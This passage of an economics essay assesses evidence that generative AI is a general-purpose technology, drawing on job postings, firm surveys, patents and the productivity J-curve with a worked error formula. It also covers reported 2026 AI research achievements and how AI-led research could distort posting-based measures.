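Baily and colleagues describe several ways generative AI could help researchers, from restoring imperfect telescope images to drafting grant applications. Their evidence that researchers actually use it is less convincing. They point to a rise in AI patents, but the index they use reached its higher level in 2019, well before ChatGPT, and an AI patent may well reflect research on AI rather than research that uses it. They also count about 60 listed companies per quarter that mention AI within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors. A company that talks about its "AI research" would be counted even if it used no AI in its laboratories.

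Their third indicator is a classification of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in which programmers and scientists are far more common than in the workforce. Bick and colleagues argue that such figures may be unreliable because the classifying software usually has no information about the user's occupation and so puts many conversations into generic categories. In OpenAI's data, more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers.

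Events in 2026 provide better evidence. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, as The Decoder reported. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

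AI is clearly a method of invention in mathematics and in AI research. How far this extends to other fields depends partly on how quickly researchers can check an idea. A computer can verify a proof, and a programmer can often test new code within minutes, but a new drug still needs years of trials. Anthropic's estimate comes from a company whose staff know the technology unusually well. It concerns AI research done with AI, so it is stronger evidence that AI keeps improving than that AI leads to innovation in other industries.

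The main approaches compare as follows:

| Evidence | What it observes | Criteria it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings (Goldfarb and colleagues) | Skills that employers look for | Wide use, innovation in application sectors and, less directly, ongoing improvement | Whether researchers improve the technology or only use it |
| Publications (Cockburn and colleagues) | Fields in which researchers publish AI papers | Ongoing improvement, innovation in application sectors, method of invention | Commercial use and unpublished company research |
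| Patents (Cockburn and colleagues) | Inventions that organisations protect | Ongoing improvement, innovation in application sectors | Adoption and changes that nobody patents |
| Task ratings (Eloundou and colleagues) | Tasks that AI could speed up | Potential for wide use | Actual use, costs and reorganisation |
| Worker surveys (Bick and colleagues) | Tasks for which workers say they use AI | Wide use | New products and changes in how firms operate |
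| Mixed indicators (Baily and colleagues) | Computing costs, product examples, patents and company statements | All three, plus method of invention | How common complementary innovation is outside software |

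## What can job postings show about AI's use and its effect on productivity?

Job postings show where employers are trying to build their own AI expertise. They miss much of the AI that firms use, and they don't measure productivity. They reveal progressively less about each step needed to get from a posting to a productivity gain: filling the job, using the technology, reorganising work around it, and producing more from the same labour and capital.

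### Why did so few hospitals advertise AI jobs?

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis encountered this problem in an earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2020). They found that under 3 percent of American hospitals posted any job requiring AI skills from 2015 to 2018. A preliminary version, *Machine Learning in Healthcare*, reports that 126 of 4,556 hospitals posted a total of 1,479 AI jobs, or about 1 in every 1,250 hospital postings. In finance and insurance, the rate was about 1 in 174.

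Of the hospitals' AI postings, 965 were administrative and only 105 were clinical, even though clinical jobs made up 60 percent of all hospital postings and press coverage at the time focused on diagnosis and treatment. The remaining 409 or so were for research, which accounted for more than a quarter of the AI postings but only 6 percent of hospital postings overall.

*Why is AI adoption in health care lagging?*, a 2022 article for the Brookings Institution, reports that 1 in 1,850 job postings in health care and social assistance listed AI skills, compared with more than 1 in 100 in the information industry. Goldfarb and Teodoridis suggest four barriers to adoption. Doctors may not trust a neural network whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Medical data are often incomplete and stored in incompatible systems. Privacy rules, slow approvals and unclear liability discourage hospitals from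 trying new tools. Finally, AI might replace some of the work of the people who decide whether to adopt it.

Their evidence for the last barrier comes from how hospitals pay doctors. At hospitals that paid doctors a salary instead of a fee for each service, the odds that a posting required AI skills were about 2.3 times as high. Professional managers are more likely to run these hospitals, and the difference did not appear in research jobs, where AI is less of a threat to whoever is hiring. But Goldfarb and Teodoridis accept that doctors who run hospitals may simply understand the technology's limits better, and that AI may not yet have been useful enough to adopt.

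A later study, *The Slow Revolution* (2026), suggests that hospitals' demand for AI skills stayed low. Of 13,843,830 hospital postings from 2015 to 2023, 0.11 percent explicitly required AI skills. The small increase over the earlier figure may not be real, because the study identified AI jobs by keywords. Jobs in information technology and research were roughly nine to twelve times as likely as administrative jobs to list AI skills. The study attributes the low demand to organisational and regulatory obstacles rather than a lack of useful applications. Postings alone cannot establish this, because a hospital would post no AI jobs whether it found AI useless or could not get permission to use it.

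A hospital can also use AI without posting AI jobs. Goldfarb and colleagues note that their data may miss software that hospitals use but other companies develop. A radiology department that buys a program to read scans still hires radiologists, as it would have anyway, while the machine-learning specialists work for the supplier. The low figures therefore show that hospitals were not building much AI themselves, but they are weaker evidence about how much AI hospitals used.

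### From postings to use

Even when a job requires AI skills, a posting shows only that an employer wants to hire. The employer may never fill the job, or may train a current employee instead. The share of postings that mention AI can also rise without any new AI jobs. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that American workplaces adopting AI between 2010 and 2018 also cut their other hiring, which alone would raise the AI share.

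AI may change how employers write postings. In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) studied 14 million postings from listed Chinese firms. Firms with more AI patents listed more skills and used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with". They argue that AI helps firms understand what their jobs require. They also cite Wiles and Horton, who found that employers given AI-written drafts posted more jobs, with less informative descriptions. Either effect could change how many skills a posting lists even if the job stays the same.

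American firms are more likely to report using AI than to post AI-related jobs. In the Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) used postings from Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass, and found that 5.5 percent of firms had an AI-related posting in 2025. In the Census Bureau's business survey, 10 percent of respondents said they used AI. The gap is probably wider among comparable firms, because firms that advertise online tend to be larger than average and large firms use AI more.

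The survey figure depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which could exclude a manufacturer that used it only for marketing or accounts. The Bureau then began asking about use in "any of its business functions". This change raised measured use from about 10 to about 18 percent, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

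The latest figure is 25.0 percent of American establishments, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. It comes from a Goldman Sachs analysis of the Census survey. Comparing it with the 10 percent from 2025 would suggest that adoption had more than doubled, which greatly exaggerates the growth. On the survey's new question, use was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Adoption has clearly grown since then, but by less than the comparison with 2025 implies.

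AI use appears more common when measured by workers instead of firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18 percent of firms said they had adopted AI. Part of the difference arises because large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to adopt AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that weighting firms by employment raises the 18 percent to 32 percent. Employees who use AI without their employer's knowledge may account for some of the remaining difference, but the surveys also ask different questions.

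Ready-made tools explain much of the gap between postings and use. A firm that builds its own fraud-detection model has to advertise for people who know machine learning, but a firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its accountants has no reason to list AI skills in its postings, because the tool requires little specialist knowledge. As AI becomes easier to use, postings will reflect a smaller part of its spread. They were probably a better guide to use in 2010–2019, when applying machine learning usually required a specialist, than they have been since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

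### Can mentions of generative AI fill the gap?

Some employers do mention generative AI in their job postings. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, counted postings that required generative-AI skills or described work with generative-AI tools to test whether adopting remote work prepared firms for AI. To estimate the causal effect, he used differences in how strongly competition for workers pushed firms to offer remote jobs. A 10-percentage-point increase in a firm's share of remote postings in 2021–2022 raised the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–2024 by about 0.4 percentage points.

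Schubert checked this measure against earnings calls, in which company executives speak to investors. A language model classified whether each firm had described its own use of generative AI, excluding products it sold to others. Industries where more firms described such use also had more firms that mentioned generative AI in job postings, and one measure accounted for 45 percent of the variation in the other.

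That reasonably supports using postings to compare broad industries. It doesn't show that postings correctly identify which firms within an industry use AI, and some industries may just talk about AI more, both to investors and to applicants. Schubert acknowledges that the measure misses informal use by existing staff and doesn't directly measure productivity.

Among the calls that mentioned investment to support generative AI, about a third referred to outside vendors, 18 percent to preparing and storing data, and 13 percent to training staff. Reliance on vendors helps explain why AI use can spread without firms hiring specialists. Investment in data preparation and staff training is poorly recorded in official statistics.

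### The productivity J-curve

Redesigned processes, trained staff and organised data are intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a general-purpose technology requires a lot of this capital, and that leaving it out makes measured productivity growth too low at first and too high later.

Suppose an insurer with 100 employees assigns 10 of them to redesign its claims process around AI. For a year, it handles 10 percent fewer claims with the same payroll. Statisticians record a fall in productivity because they count the ten employees' work as an input but do not count the new process as an output. The following year, the ten return to their old jobs and the firm handles more claims than ever. Productivity seems to jump because the new process contributes to output but is not counted as an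 input. The error in measured productivity first dips and then rises, tracing a curve shaped roughly like a J.

The 2018 working paper, also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, derives a formula for the error in the growth of total factor productivity. In simplified notation:

true growth − measured growth = Σⱼ (*m*ⱼ − 1) × *s*ⱼ × (*i*ⱼ − *k*)

The sum covers each type *j* of measured investment, such as software. *m*ⱼ is the total value that comes with each dollar invested, so *m*ⱼ − 1 is the hidden part, which includes the cost of adjusting to the new equipment. *s*ⱼ is the investment's share of measured output, *i*ⱼ is the investment's growth rate and *k* is the growth rate of the capital stock.

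Suppose one type of investment makes up 2 percent of output, and every measured dollar comes with $2 of hidden investment, so *m* is 3. If investment grows by 25 percent a year and the capital stock by 5 percent, the error is 2 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. If official growth is 0.7 percent, true growth is then 1.5 percent. If investment later stops growing while the capital stock still grows by 5 percent, the error becomes 2 × 0.02 × (−0.05) = −0.002, and official growth is 0.2 percentage points too high. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, however much hidden investment there still is.

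This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no distortion from research and development, where firms had invested steadily for decades. After adjusting for the intangibles that accompany software and computer hardware, however, they estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official measures showed. They found that the effects of AI-related intangibles were still "small but growing".

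The estimate is uncertain, and the 2018 draft had put it at 22 percent. It is based on stock prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the method attributes the difference to intangible capital and adjustment costs. That works only if markets price firms correctly. With AI, the method could easily count investors' enthusiasm as organisational capital.

Job postings could provide a check independent of stock prices. A bank that advertises for people to organise its customer data, redesign its loan process and train its staff is probably investing in intangible capital. Researchers could count such postings alongside AI postings, then see whether productivity later rises more in the firms and industries that posted them. Researchers would miss the insurer's ten employees, who were already on the payroll, and would not learn whether a redesign like the bank's worked.

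### Does the J-curve excuse any delay?

Optimists can use the J-curve to explain weak productivity growth as a sign of hidden investment, but some of the theory's claims can be tested. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that a technology whose investments generate no significant intangibles would not qualify as general-purpose at that time. They also found that hidden investment did not explain the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004. With their adjustment, the slowdown was larger, at 1.68 percentage points a year compared with 1.23 in the official data, because hidden investment had also been large before 2004.

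The theory doesn't specify when productivity gains should appear. Electric motors took about forty years to produce large gains in factories, so a few disappointing years are weak evidence about AI. The theory is easier to test inside firms, where researchers can look for both the early costs and the later gains.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census surveys covering 2017 and 2021 to compare AI use with productivity in American manufacturing. A one-standard-deviation increase in the paper's index of AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity at first. Over time, early adopters that survived grew faster on average. Among younger plants, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021.

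This pattern resembles a J-curve, but McElheran and colleagues attribute the initial fall mostly to real disruption rather than faulty measurement. Factories using AI held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. About half of the loss at older plants came from abandoning management practices that had raised productivity. A plant that does this is losing intangible capital, at least for a while, whereas the insurer in the example was building it. The gains are less certain than the losses because the estimates of the gains exclude firms that did not survive. The AI in these factories also predates ChatGPT, so generative AI may not follow the same pattern.

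Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise productivity only slightly, even if the gains are measured correctly. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. The published version (Acemoglu 2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. According to MIT Sloan, he assumed that AI could profitably perform only about 5 percent of tasks within the decade. Given the 0.66 percent estimate, that implies an average saving of about 13 percent.

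The calculation is a useful check on grand forecasts, because large savings on a few tasks cannot transform an economy. But it covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work, not new products or faster research. The 5 percent assumption also looks low now that AI agents can do long programming jobs, though surveys of workers suggest that most use is still shallow.

National statistics cannot yet show whether AI is raising productivity. American labour productivity outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The annualised rate for that quarter alone was 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Acemoglu's upper limit for AI's effect on productivity is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small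 to detect in figures that vary this much.

Labour productivity also rises when workers have more equipment. Lichtenberg reports that annual American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. Productivity growth of 2.1 percent is therefore compatible with Acemoglu's forecast, with the early part of a J-curve, and with a modest gain that AI has already produced.

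### If AI does the research

Goldfarb and colleagues treat research job postings as a sign of innovation because research has always needed researchers. If AI takes over much of researchers' work, postings could fall while innovation rises. This is an inference, not a finding from these studies, but it is worth taking seriously given Anthropic's estimate of how much research its AI already leads.

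Suppose a drug company advertises 20 research jobs a year that require machine learning. AI systems then take over most of the design and analysis of its experiments. The company now advertises 5 such jobs and finds more promising drugs than before. If firms in many industries did the same, there would be fewer research postings for machine learning. Those postings would probably also be spread less evenly across industries, since some small industries would have none left. The measures that made machine learning the leading candidate in 2019 would then make it appear less important, even though its effect on innovation had grown.

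Cheaper research might instead lead firms to attempt much more of it and to hire people to choose the problems, run the laboratories and check the results. Research postings would then keep rising, though perhaps for people with different skills. To tell these cases apart, economists would have to compare postings with research output, such as new drugs, products and patents, and with firms' spending on computing for research.
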